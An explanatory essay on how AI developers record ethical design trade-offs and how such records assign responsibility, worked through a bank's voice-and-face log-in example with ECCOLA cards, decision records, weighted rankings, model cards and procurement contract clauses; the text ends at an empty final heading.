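# Documenting design trade-offs in AI projects and how it spreads responsibility among developers

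## What is a documented design trade-off, and who can be responsible for it?

A design trade-off is a choice that improves one valued aspect of a system by giving up some of another. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems routinely make such choices, and ethics guidance advises them to record the choices and their reasons. For example, a bank might let customers log in by speaking a phrase, but the voice check sometimes locks out a real customer and sometimes lets in an impostor. Collecting an image of the customer's face as well can make the system more accurate, but it reduces customers' privacy. The bank then holds two kinds of biometric data instead of one, and a customer whose face image leaks cannot replace their face as they would a password.

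Accuracy and privacy are both ethics aspects of the log-in system, meaning properties with moral weight. So are fairness (the voice check may fail more often for some accents) and explainability (the bank may be unable to tell a customer why the check failed). Many engineering compromises have no moral weight. Using more memory to make a page load slightly faster, for example, usually needs no moral justification.

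A decision record is a dated note of a design choice, the options considered, the reasons for it, the expected drawbacks and the people who decided. For the log-in system, the note might list voice alone, voice with a one-time code, and voice with a face image, and then explain why the team thought the third option justified the loss of privacy. The developers are all those who design or build the system, including the data scientist who trains the face-matching model and the engineer who sets up storage for the images. The client is whoever commissions and pays for the work without doing it. This is the bank if an outside firm builds the system, or a senior manager if the bank's own staff do. Sign-off is a recorded approval by someone who had the power to refuse. That manager's written approval of the face images counts as sign-off, but a junior engineer's initials on the same page do not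 if the engineer could not have stopped the feature.

### Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame

Everyday speech uses these four words almost interchangeably, but they can fall on different people in the same project.

A person is responsible for a choice if others can morally credit or blame them for it and its results. The engineer who proposed the face images and the manager who approved them are both partly responsible for the loss of privacy, provided they understood it and could have chosen otherwise. Accountability means having to explain and justify a choice to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The manager is accountable if the bank's risk committee can demand an explanation and order the feature's removal. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. If the images leak, the bank may have to compensate its customers. Blame is the judgement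 that someone did wrong. Customers might blame an engineer who knew that the image store had no encryption and kept quiet.

The bank could be liable for a leak that no employee deserves blame for. A manager may have to account for a choice that a team made before the manager arrived. An engineer can be partly responsible for a bad outcome without anyone asking them to explain it, which is probably usual in a large organisation.

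An AI system cannot itself be responsible for a design trade-off, according to a view that *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (Agbese, Alanen and colleagues, 2021) takes from the researchers Andreas Theodorou and Virginia Dignum. On this view, ethical AI gives people and organisations more responsibility rather than making machines responsible for their decisions.

Dignum also supplied the vocabulary for much of the research on how AI developers handle ethics. In *Responsible Autonomy* (2017), she grouped accountability, responsibility and transparency into a scheme called ART. In this scheme, accountability means that developers owe other people, such as users, an explanation and justification of their decisions. Researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, who applied the scheme in their studies of developers, treat responsibility as a developer's own sense of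 obligation to act well.

A developer who owes an explanation can hand over a written record. That record is much weaker evidence of the developer's attitude, since people can fill in every field without caring about the answers, or care a great deal and write nothing. Responsibility in the sense of fair credit and blame depends instead on what people knew and what they could have done, so an engineer who feels no obligation may still deserve blame for the leak.

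### Where the advice comes from

Designers recorded their reasons long before anyone recommended doing so as an ethical safeguard. Research on design rationale, meaning the reasoning behind a design and the methods for capturing it, goes back to 1970, when Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel described Issue-Based Information Systems. Their method lays out a problem as issues, positions on each issue, and arguments for and against each position. They intended it for planning and public decisions. Software researchers took up the approach in the 1980s and added their own notations. One of these comes close to documenting a trade-off, because it sets out each decision as a question, several options and the criteria for choosing among them, so that a reader can see which criterion a rejected option would have served better.

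Working programmers have often preferred something lighter. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) describes the architecture decision record, a short text file that covers a single decision and the competing considerations behind it. It reserves these files for decisions that affect, for example, a system's structure, interfaces or non-functional characteristics (qualities such as security or speed, as opposed to features). The record is meant to help a programmer who finds a puzzling old decision. Without knowing the reason for it, the programmer can only accept or reverse it blindly, and reversing it may do damage that nobody notices, for instance because the decision supported a requirement that the team had not yet tested. In the bank's case, an engineer who joins two years later and finds a store of face images would not know whether deleting them would break the log-in.

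The purpose of the documentation here is to help people remember the decision. Cognitect's argument is about the project's value and does not depend on anyone judging the people who made the decision.

Under the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, whoever decides on a trade-off must be accountable for how they made the choice and must keep it under review. The group expected its requirements for AI systems to conflict in practice. It advised developers to acknowledge each trade-off openly and weigh the risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, the system should not go ahead in that form. Any decision to accept a trade-off should be reasoned and properly documented. The guidelines were voluntary and separate from legal duties to keep records.

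*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) similarly recommends a context-specific justification for giving one ethics aspect more weight than another. It links documentation directly to accountability for how developers reached their design decisions. It also retains part of the older purpose, suggesting that the explanations may help with similar tensions in later projects.

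### ECCOLA and its card on trade-offs

Guidelines of this kind have not worked well with programmers. Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2020), in *ECCOLA*, cite earlier research that found little or no effect on practice from the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. They designed ECCOLA to be more usable. It is a deck of 21 cards that developers and product owners can add to their existing working method. The cards cover eight themes, with six cards on transparency; three on safety and security; three on accountability; two each on fairness, data, agency and oversight, and wellbeing; and one on the analysis of stakeholders, the people with an interest in the system.

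Each card gives a motivation, a list of questions or actions, and a practical example, with half the card left blank for notes. The card on communication, for instance, prompts developers to ask what the system is for and whether users know they are dealing with an AI. Its example contrasts a clear statement of what data a product collects, and why, with a phone app that says only that it needs the camera.

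Teams produce records as they use the deck. According to the *Game sheet* that explains the method, a team chooses the relevant cards at the start of each sprint (a short, fixed period of work) and writes down its choices and the reasons for them. During the sprint it notes any action it takes because of a card, and at the end it checks whether it did what it had planned. *ECCOLA* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the method, recommends that teams also explain why they set other cards aside. The bank's developers could still ignore the card on privacy and data, but they would have to record that they had done so.

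Before designing the deck, the Jyväskylä researchers had five student teams use RESOLVEDD, a business ethics procedure for making decisions by answering set questions in writing. It made the development process more transparent and got the teams talking about ethics. But it suited software work badly, and the students quickly lost their commitment to it once they no longer had to use it. For the deck, the researchers kept the idea of having users write as they work. They took the card format from Essence, a theory of software engineering, and most of the first version's ethical content from guidelines by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. They then tried three versions on 27 student teams developing ideas for autonomous shipping. The teams' notes on the cards showed that they had analysed ethical issues and changed their ideas as a result, although they found the early versions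 cumbersome. Later trials included a blockchain project, workshops with researchers and a small number of companies.

By 2021, Vakkuri and colleagues were saying that using the deck produces a "paper trail of choices and trade-offs" that others can use to evaluate how trustworthy a system is. They do not claim that the deck produces ethical systems. They had no accepted measure of an ethical AI system to test against, and the earlier trials had no control groups. Their evidence supports only the conclusion that teams using the cards discuss ethical questions and leave notes about them.

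Card #4 in the ECCOLA deck, "Documenting trade-offs", belongs to the transparency theme. This is a little surprising, because the European expert group had dealt with trade-offs under accountability, next to auditing, redress and the reduction of negative impacts. ECCOLA has a card for each of those three topics under accountability, but it groups trade-offs with explainability and communication. Responsibility has no theme of its own, although the first version of the deck, which drew on Dignum's scheme, treated it as one of the main things for a team to work on.

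A later analysis, *Governance in Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (Agbese, Alanen and colleagues, 2023), suggests that the card still serves accountability. It compared every card with a set of general principles for keeping business records. Card #4 was one of only four that fully matched the principle of accountability, which in the paper's coding covered documentation, auditing and a structure showing who makes decisions. The card only partly covered how long to keep records, how to dispose of them and how to make sure people can find them again. These gaps matter because a bank that deleted its reasons for collecting face images a year before the leak would have gained little from writing them down. The analysis is modest evidence, since the coding required interpretation and the team included several of ECCOLA's developers.

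Vakkuri and colleagues (2020) claim that the deck as a whole raises awareness of ethical issues and makes the development process more transparent. They do not argue there that records improve dealings with clients or relieve individual developers.

A separate deck, published online as *Select multiple cards*, comes closer to the point about clients. Its own card #4 prompts developers to ask how they are making trade-off judgements, who is responsible for settling a conflict between principles, and whether anyone is documenting the reasons for the priority they chose. In the card's example, which is close to the bank's problem, a company improves a service by tailoring it to personal data but reduces privacy. According to the card, documenting the trade-off improves relations with stakeholders, a group that includes clients but is much wider. The card offers no evidence for this benefit.

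### Two claims about the record

The advice to document trade-offs therefore rests partly on the claim that a written record makes people answerable for their choices. In the bank's case, the risk committee could read what the team knew about the loss of privacy, which alternatives it turned down, and who approved the result. Without the record, the committee would depend on what people remember or admit to remembering after something has gone wrong.

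The other claim is that the record eases the burden on the individual developer. Another card in the *Select multiple cards* deck states that when an AI system causes harm, responsibility often falls on its developers. Peters and colleagues, quoted in *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (Antikainen, Agbese and colleagues, 2021), come closest to promising relief from this burden. They recommend a systematic process that leaves a record of the team's values and reasons. They write that such a process cannot guarantee a harmless product, but it will reduce risk and "provide professionals with the reassurance of acting responsibly".

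A developer may feel reassured about a decision and still be just as responsible for it. But Antikainen and colleagues also propose a procedure that would spread the decision itself among stakeholders. Each stakeholder distributes 21 tokens among the ECCOLA cards according to what seems to matter most for the finished product, and the totals set the team's priorities. The team then documents its decisions and who ratified them. If the bank ran its project this way, security staff, compliance officers and managers would all have helped rank privacy against other priorities, and the engineer could point to a file that showed it. The procedure was a conceptual proposal that its designers had not yet tested.

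The two claims are in tension. A record that makes people answerable has to show who decided what, and an engineer named in the record of the choice to collect face images is easier to blame than one whose part nobody wrote down. The engineer is relieved of responsibility if the record shows that someone else made the decision, but that person then becomes responsible. The engineer may also be relieved if the record lists so many participants that no one seems to have made the decision. The risk committee then has a full account of the choice but no particular person to question about it.

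## How do developers settle a trade-off and write down the reasons?

Developers settle many trade-offs without noticing, which leaves no decision to record. A data scientist at the bank might pick the model with the best test results, and someone might realise only later that this choice limited what staff can tell a customer whom the voice check has locked out. In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Conrad Sanderson and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO warn that such ad hoc choices are likely where an organisation has no policy on trade-offs. The outcome then depends on what individual team members know about AI ethics, what they prefer, and whether they understand the effects on other people. Explicit policies can also fail if staff follow them too rigidly.

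Their proposed framework has three parts. At the start of design, the team describes what the system is for and whom it will affect, looks for likely tensions between ethics aspects, and considers how to resolve them. It then sets priorities by ranking one aspect above another or giving several aspects different weights. Finally, it writes down why each trade-off is justified for this particular system. Laws and company policies can guide the team, but they are too general to settle a case like the bank's. Developers are unlikely to learn from a privacy policy whether a 10% gain in accuracy justifies storing face images. Sanderson and colleagues did not test the framework on a real project.

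Looking for tensions early includes checking the safeguards. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, gives the example of audit logs, which improve accountability but create privacy risks. At the bank, a log of failed attempts would help staff explain a lockout, but it would also show when customers tried to reach their accounts. Participants in the training are asked to look for alternative measures when one requirement seriously undermines another. They do not have to remove every tension, but they do have to explain which requirements matter most in the context and why they find a trade-off acceptable or unacceptable.

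### Five ways of settling a trade-off

Sanderson and colleagues compare five methods and expect none of them to suit every organisation or system.

The simplest method is to choose a dominant aspect and give it priority. If the bank decides that accuracy comes first, it collects the face images. The choice may be based on cost, technical difficulty, regulatory requirements or user preferences. This method takes very little effort, but it leaves no room for a balanced solution, and nobody properly assesses the risks and benefits. Sanderson and colleagues associate it with "ethics washing", in which an organisation does the minimum needed to look ethical. The method may be good enough when the other aspects hardly suffer, but the team has to check that they don't.

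Risk reduction begins with an event that the bank wants to avoid, such as an impostor getting into an account. The team estimates the risk from how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. It then works out how much it would have to infringe another aspect, here privacy, to reduce that risk. Finally, it adds safeguards to offset some of the harm to privacy, such as stronger security for the images. The advantage is that priorities follow from the needs of the actual system. If voice alone makes impersonation rare enough, the bank has no case for collecting faces. However, the team may miss some dangers or estimate them badly, and it may lack the expertise to do better. Even with safeguards such as encryption, which makes a leak less likely, the bank still holds a face image that the customer might have preferred to keep private. Sanderson and colleagues add that this method brings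 in ethics only after the team has done much of the design.

Requirements engineering, the discipline of finding out what a system must do and for whom, starts earlier and has long dealt with conflicting demands. The team draws a graph that links each possible model and data type to the ethics aspects it affects, and marks each link with a plus or a minus and a numerical estimate where it has one. *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (Maalej, Pham and Chazette, 2023) includes such a graph for a system that recommends cultural news. One option, a large neural network, predicted readers' interests better but was harder to explain and used more energy.

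Sanderson and colleagues adapted the graph to a bank's log-in system. The developers can choose between a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method, and a deep neural network, which learns patterns through many layers of calculation. In the example, the neural network adds 5% accuracy but makes the system less explainable. Using face data as well as voice adds 10% accuracy but reduces privacy. The figures are illustrative, and the example does not show whether the two gains would add up to 15%.

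Even so, the graph is useful because it separates two choices that a manager might treat as one. The bank could adopt the neural network without collecting facial data, or collect facial data and keep the older, more explainable model.

"Accuracy" still needs a definition, because locking out a real customer and admitting an impostor are different errors, and a change that reduces one may increase the other. Maalej and colleagues advise developers and stakeholders to agree on a measure and an acceptable level instead of asking for a model that is as accurate as possible. Where an exact figure would be premature, they suggest a range, such as 80 to 89.9% for the first release. Agreeing on a level could settle the bank's problem, because if the neural network reaches that level with voice alone, the extra 10% from face images is a weak reason to give up privacy.

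Requirements analysis lets the team see several trade-offs together while it can still change the design. But the graph becomes crowded as the number of models, data types and aspects grows, and a complex system may need several graphs. The team also cannot use a graph to determine how much privacy is worth. Where the arguments are subjective, Maalej and colleagues suggest negotiation or group estimation and, for products with a large public, surveys or votes among users. They based their advice mainly on their own experience, and they acknowledge that researchers have yet to show how well these techniques suit AI.

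### Ranking the log-in options

A weighted ranking turns the comparison into arithmetic. The team gives each option a score between 0 and 1 on each aspect, where a higher score is always better. It also gives each aspect a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The overall score is the sum of each weight multiplied by the corresponding score:

S = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + (w₃ × s₃)

The scores below are invented. They keep the direction of every effect in the log-in example, but another team could reasonably choose different numbers.

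| Option | Accuracy | Explainability | Privacy | S with equal weights | S with weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, voice | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.733 | 0.605 |
| Neural network, voice | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.633 | 0.670 |
| Neural network, voice and face | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.567 | 0.805 |

With equal weights, the older model comes first and the face option last. Changing only the weights, to 0.7 for accuracy and 0.15 for each of the other two aspects, reverses the order completely. The older model then scores (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.15 × 0.9) + (0.15 × 0.8) = 0.605 and comes last.

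The neural network with voice alone is second in both rankings, but it comes first with weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.1 for explainability and 0.4 for privacy, scoring 0.71 against 0.66 for each of the others. Anyone who can set the weights after seeing the scores can pick a winner first and then choose weights that produce it. The record therefore has to show who set the weights and why, and preferably whether they did so before the scoring. Equal weights also need a reason, since they imply that privacy matters exactly as much as accuracy.

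According to Sanderson and colleagues, ranking has the advantages of being quantitative and of covering an organisation's wider policies as well as technical matters. Its weakness is that many of the numbers are subjective. They note that it is hard to express how egalitarian an option is as a precise figure, although a team could still score it.

Adding the scores also allows a large gain on one aspect to make up for any loss on another. If the face option scored zero for privacy, it would still get 0.76 with the accuracy-heavy weights and come first. A team that considers some losses unacceptable should set a minimum score for each aspect before ranking the options.

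### Six conditions for overriding an aspect

Principlism, the fifth method, comes from medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed it in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, using general principles such as respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, promoting welfare and justice. Users of the method first specify what a principle means for the case at hand. For example, they might turn justice into a rule against using ethnicity to decide who gets access to a resource. Where principles still conflict, they balance them. As Sanderson and colleagues summarise it, a decision to override an aspect must meet six conditions:

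1. There is a stronger justification for favouring one aspect than for favouring the other.
2. Overriding the aspect has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally preferable alternative is available.
4. The infringement is the smallest that will achieve the purpose.
5. The decision-makers minimise the negative effects of the infringement.
6. They treat the people affected impartially.

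These conditions would give the bank's developers a good deal of work. To meet the second, they need evidence that face images would stop the impostors who currently get through. For the third, they have to consider voice with a one-time code, which the ranking left out because nobody had entered it. Under the fourth, they might ask for a face only when a customer makes a large transfer, and under the fifth they might encrypt the images and delete them when an account closes. The sixth requires them to check who gets locked out. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) cites research which found that commercial face recognition systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

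The first condition is the hardest to apply. In *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, the philosopher Tomlinson examined five of the conditions from the book's 1994 edition and argued that most of them only test whether a conflict is real. If a one-time code stops just as many impostors, the bank can protect accounts without taking face images, and nobody has to decide whether security outweighs privacy. If no such alternative exists, these conditions show that the conflict is unavoidable but not which side should win. He thinks the requirement for a stronger justification does not help, because it assumes the judgement it is supposed to support.

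One of Tomlinson's examples is a doctor who breaks a promise to take her son to the library because a patient will otherwise die. Beauchamp and Childress regard the emergency as a sufficient reason. Tomlinson replies that they have justified breaking the promise only by assuming that the patient's life ranks above it, without giving a reason for that ranking. Nobody objects in this case because almost everyone agrees with the ranking. In a disputed case, leaving the ranking unexplained amounts to asserting one side's intuition.

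This criticism seems right about the first condition, but the others are still useful because they can catch avoidable trade-offs, in which a team gave up privacy without looking for an alternative. Many bad trade-offs in software are probably of this kind. For the conflicts that remain, Sanderson and colleagues suggest several ways to justify a decision. A team might ask whether the measure is proportionate to the problem, does the most for the people who are worst off, or produces the greatest total benefit. These tests can support different decisions. Fewer thefts across all accounts might justify the face images on the ground of total benefit, while concern for the worst off might count against them if the customers whom the face check rejects most often already have trouble using the bank.

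Different developers may therefore meet the same conditions and make different choices. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) offers some evidence that people in the industry reason differently. Practitioners worked through three scenarios about AI agents in business, and some emphasized customers more, some design and others ethics. If developers record only that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, readers can't see this difference, so developers should also state what they based that judgment on.

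Principlism gives developers a common vocabulary and a set of prompts that they can put almost directly into the record. Sanderson and colleagues consider it a stronger basis for written justifications than the other methods, but they recognise that AI development lacks the common goals, long professional history and professional accountability that support the method in medicine.

The bank could combine these methods, using a graph to find the options, a ranking to show its priorities, and the six conditions to test the option it chooses.

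### The finished record

Suppose the bank gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and chooses the neural network with voice and face. Sanderson and colleagues demand a justification but do not prescribe a form for the record, so the example below adds fields from software practice. All its details are invented, and a real record would give people's names as well as their roles.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
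| Title and date | Decision 14: face images for log-in. 9 November 2026. Accepted. |
| Context | The voice check locks out some real customers and admits some impostors. Losses from impersonation rose this year. Customers cannot replace a face or a voice after a leak. This decision depends on Decision 6, which keeps all biometric data on our own servers. |
| Options | A: older model with voice. B: neural network with voice. C: neural network with voice and face. D: option B with a one-time code sent to the customer's phone. |
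| Decision | We will use C for customers who agree to it. Customers who refuse will use D. |
| Reasons | C scored 0.805, B 0.670 and A 0.605, with weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.15 each for explainability and privacy. The head of fraud proposed these weights before the scoring because an impostor can empty a customer's account. With equal weights, A would have won. We did not score D. We rejected it as the default because a thief who has the customer's phone also receives the code. |
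| Who bears the cost | Customers who give us a face image bear the risk of a leak. Customers whom the system rejects will get a vaguer explanation than option A would allow. |
| Who decided | The data science lead recommended C. The head of digital banking approved the weights and the decision, and had the power to refuse both. |
| Dissent | The privacy officer preferred D for everyone, and objects that we do not know how often impostors have the customer's phone. |
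| Review date | 10 May 2027, or earlier if images leak or the face check fails more often for one group of customers. By then we will have tested D. |

The most useful sentence in this record may be the one that gives the result under equal weights. It shows a reader who has never seen the models that the decision depended on a priority, which the reader can then ask the head of digital banking about. A record with only the winning score of 0.805 would look more objective but explain less about how the decision was made.

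Naming the people a decision could harm also matters, because they may not be the people who benefit. The bank saves money when fraud falls, but customers bear most of the risk from a leak. A general statement that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks would hide this.

As the dissent shows, the bank has not met the third of the six conditions, because it has not found out whether the one-time code would work nearly as well. The team has at least admitted this and set a date for finding out. The privacy officer's objection also gives the reviewers something specific to test.

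### Architecture decision records

Several of these fields come from the architecture decision record, a short text file that Michael Nygard described for Cognitect in 2011. His format has a title, context, decision, status and consequences. The context describes the competing pressures, including political and social ones, in neutral language. The decision is a full sentence beginning "We will", and the consequences include bad ones as well as good. The file should be one or two pages long, because developers don't read or update long documents.

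When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. If the bank stops collecting faces in 2027, an investigator could still find out why it started in 2026. Editing the old file to match the new policy would make this much harder.

Nygard's format has no separate fields for the options that the team rejected, the people who decided, or the people left worse off by the decision. A developer could put some of this under context or consequences, but the template doesn't prompt them to. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), a guide on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, adds some of what is missing. It recommends listing all the serious alternatives with their pros and cons, stating how confident the team is, and noting any changes that should lead it to reconsider. In organisations where developers must seek advice before deciding, the record should also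 summarise that advice.

The early evidence for the format was slight. Cognitect had used it for about three months on a few projects, with six to ten developers rotating through them. All the developers said they appreciated the context the records gave them, and the company described early feedback from clients as positive. The format has since become a de facto standard, although *Context Matters* (Vaidhyanathan, 2026) describes its adoption as inconsistent.

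Keeping each decision in its own file has a drawback, because one decision often depends on another. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, collected 1,060 records from 36 software projects and closely examined 60 of the records. They looked for premises, which are earlier decisions that, if reversed, would require the team to review a later one. In 16 of 58 cases, the later record did not refer to its premise at all. In a British government publishing tool, for instance, a decision about storing each version of a document depended on an earlier choice of a local database, but the later record did not mention that choice.

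Two language models identified the premises, so the count is approximate. A person checked 32 of them and agreed with the models on 30 about whether the record mentioned the premise. Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three accepted decisions that still depended on a reversed one, although their search was incomplete. The practical damage may therefore be small, but the precaution takes little effort. The bank's record names Decision 6 so that anyone who proposes moving biometric data to an outside company will know to look at the face images again.

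AI tools now write many of these records. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion among 22 practitioners and researchers, several of whom mentioned documenting decisions as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI in their work. But the participants insisted on human judgement for the reasons behind a decision. The group was small and had volunteered, but the distinction matters for trade-offs because an AI tool could easily make a persuasive case for face images with reasons that nobody at the bank had considered when they made the decision. The tool can safely format the options and check for missing fields, but the people who decided should supply the reasons.

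### Eight design questions

An architecture decision record can cover any software decision, so it does not prompt developers to consider choices that are particular to machine learning. Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, set out eight questions for this purpose:

- What should the model achieve?
- Which training examples show the desired behaviour?
- Which features of those examples are relevant?
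- What kinds of pattern should the model use, and how complex are they?
- How will developers compare competing versions of the model?
- How will the learning algorithm search for the best version?
- How should the system present its output?
- How will developers evaluate performance in actual use?

The bank would deal with the face images under the questions on examples and features, and with the neural network under the question on patterns. When it reached the question on output, it would find a choice that was missing from the ranking. A voice model typically produces a degree of similarity, so someone has to decide how similar a voice must be before the system lets the caller in. A stricter threshold admits fewer impostors but locks out more customers.

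Developers answer these questions while designing the model and commit to an expectation of how it will behave. Enni and Assent compare this to scientists registering the plan of an experiment before they run it. If the model later behaves differently, the developers can tell whether they built it wrongly or started from a wrong assumption.

They illustrate the benefit with a type of neural network for recognising images. Developers had assumed that these networks learn to recognise increasingly complex shapes, but later experiments showed that the networks relied heavily on texture. Researchers could test the assumption because they knew what it was. Similarly, the bank's developers might expect the voice model to rely on the sound of a customer's voice, then discover that it has learned to recognise the background noise in the customer's home.

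Enni and Assent demonstrate the full method on a fictitious image classifier, with invented reasons. The example shows how to answer the questions, but it isn't evidence that answering them helps teams make better choices. A developer could also answer all eight questions thoroughly and still leave out information the bank needs, such as who approved the face images, who objected, and who would be harmed by a leak.

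### Model cards

A model card is a one- or two-page document that accompanies a finished model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections for it: the model's basic details, its intended use, factors that may affect its performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats with recommendations. The factors include groups of people, equipment, and surroundings. The results should cover each group separately and combinations of groups, such as older women, because an average can hide a high error rate for some people.

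The log-in system's card would give the rates of false rejections and false acceptances for customers of different ages, sexes and skin types. It would also include a warning against unintended uses, such as identifying people in a crowd. A customer or regulator would learn much more from the card than from the decision record about how well the system works, but less about why the bank built it this way.

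Developers can record some of their reasons in a model card. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers report all the main types of error and explain which ones they prioritised and why. They give the example of surveillance, where the people watching may most want to avoid missing someone, while the people being watched may care more about false alarms. The section on ethical considerations covers sensitive data, possible harms and who might suffer them, and what the developers did to reduce the risks.

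One of their two sample cards shows how little of a trade-off this format may record. It describes a model that detects toxic comments online and ignores a user's history for privacy reasons. This is a trade-off if the history would have made the model more accurate, but the card does not report whether it would have, what alternatives the developers considered, or who made the decision.

Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creators' honesty, and they recommend other checks, such as audits by outsiders. A decision record also depends on honesty, since an outsider can repeat a test of the face check but cannot easily verify what the bank's managers were thinking. The two documents work better together. Enni and Assent suggest adding the answers to their questions to a model card, and the bank could attach its decision record in the same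 way. If it published only the card, customers could find out how often the face check fails for people like them, but not that the privacy officer had wanted a one-time code instead.

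## What does the record do between a developer and a client?

Suppose the bank had paid an outside firm to build its log-in system. The record of the decision on face images would then pass between two organisations with different interests. The firm wants payment and no complaints afterwards. The bank wants fewer impostors, and someone to hold to account if they keep getting in. A shared record can help both of them:

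| Stage | What the client gains | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | It can compare the options and their drawbacks while it can still refuse. | The client cannot easily claim later that the firm promised high accuracy with no loss of privacy. |
| During the work | It sees what a change will cost before approving it. | It can charge for extra work that the client requested. |
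| At handover | Its staff learn the system's assumptions and limits. | It has warned the client against unsuitable uses. |
| In a dispute | It can show what the firm knew and promised. | It can show what the client knew and approved. |

Either side could use the record against the other in a dispute, so both have a reason to watch what goes into it.

### Customer need as a reason to document

Clients were already a common reason for keeping records before ECCOLA existed. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies that developed AI, from a healthcare software firm with fewer than 25 employees to a consultancy with more than 100,000. All six considered ethics useful to their organisation but said their development practices took no account of it.

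They did document their work, however. Five of the six, from four of the companies, wanted to keep track of who decided what and why, and did so mainly through documentation. Three of these five gave customer need as one reason. The researchers did not establish how good the documentation was. Much of it seems to have been notes on code, which might show who changed a threshold and when, but not who would be worse off as a result.

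The interviewees mostly thought about responsibility in terms of money, customer relations and the law. One data scientist's precautions against possible harm, for instance, were to keep to the contract and manage the project responsibly. The interviewees also left final responsibility with users, such as the doctor who decides whether to follow a system's suggestion. Yet they doubted that users could understand much of the technical detail, and one chief technology officer saw no need for staff at a paper plant to know what happened inside the system. These views are hard to reconcile, because people who must judge a system's output need to know when it is likely to be wrong.

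Six interviews from 2019 can't establish how the industry behaves now, but *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reports something similar from interviews in 2021 and 2023. Participants consistently assigned responsibility for trade-offs to people and institutions other than their own. Even one in a senior AI policy position described the role as giving information to others, who would then choose.

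### Settling expectations before the work

*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) draws on 21 interviews that CSIRO researchers held with the agency's own scientists and engineers between February and April 2021, before proposing their framework for trade-offs. One interviewee asked potential customers about access to their data in the first meetings, because a refusal could end the project. Another had to manage a client's expectations about the extra effort that privacy would require.

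Publishing was also a trade-off, because releasing methods and code lets other researchers check the work but can reduce the system's commercial value. Some clients wanted to approve any paper before the researchers submitted it. One interviewee's team addressed this during contract negotiations by explaining that CSIRO judges its researchers partly on publications. Both sides then knew what they were agreeing to and what the researchers could publish.

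If a developer and a client don't discuss a subject, each may assume that the other shares its view. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) describes this among freelancers and their clients, although it concerns using AI to do a job, not building AI systems. About 78% of the clients said they would allow AI, while 66% of the workers believed they were allowed to use it, a gap that could be due to chance. They disagreed more clearly about disclosure, with significantly more clients than workers thinking that workers should report using AI. Workers risked having a client cancel the contract and demand a refund after the job was finished. A sentence in the original agreement could have prevented the misunderstanding with almost no effort.

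It is harder to write down in advance how well an AI system will work. For *Human-Centered AI Design in Reality* (2022), Hartikainen, Väänänen and colleagues interviewed one practitioner at each of 12 companies in Finland, ten of them small or medium-sized. Seven of the 12 practitioners said they could not be sure of producing a working solution to a client's problem, because that depends on the data, the model and how the two work together. The bank's supplier would be in the same position until it had tested its model on recordings of real customers. An honest record at this stage would give the accuracy figure as a target, the date for measuring it, and what happens if the system falls short.

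### Contracts that ask for trade-offs

Public buyers have begun to require such records in their contracts. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document, provides optional terms for public bodies that buy AI systems in the EU's high-risk category. These terms require the supplier's technical documentation to cover the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system is designed to optimise. The documentation must also cover decisions about any trade-off in the technical solutions the supplier adopted to meet the clauses' requirements.

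This is close to a decision record, but the clauses don't expressly require a record of the options the supplier rejected, any dissent, or the names of the people who decided. They do require the responsible people to date and sign the test reports. If the bank used these terms, it could find out who had tested the face check but perhaps not who had recommended it.

The supplier must hand over the documentation as part of delivery and update it at least whenever it substantially modifies the system. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier gets no extra fee for this work, so a sensible firm will include the cost in its bid. The client may also audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The client pays for the audit, including a reasonable fee to the supplier, but owes no fee if the audit finds that the supplier failed to meet its obligations.

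A decision record does not change a contract merely because both sides have seen it. Sanchez-Graells complains in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the Commission's commentary gives buyers little help with fitting the clauses into the rest of their contract. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)*, written for Australian government buyers, deals with this more directly. Additional terms count only if the buyer agrees to them in writing and the parties enter them in the contract details, and the same rule covers later variations. The parties can incorporate other documents by reference, but the main terms prevail if the two conflict.

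Under terms like these, the supplier might have no contractual duty to limit the face check to large transfers, even if the bank's manager had initialed a record of that limit. To make the limit binding, the bank has to add it to the contract too. The parties can then agree on a price for the change and give their reasons for it in the decision record.

### Handover and later changes

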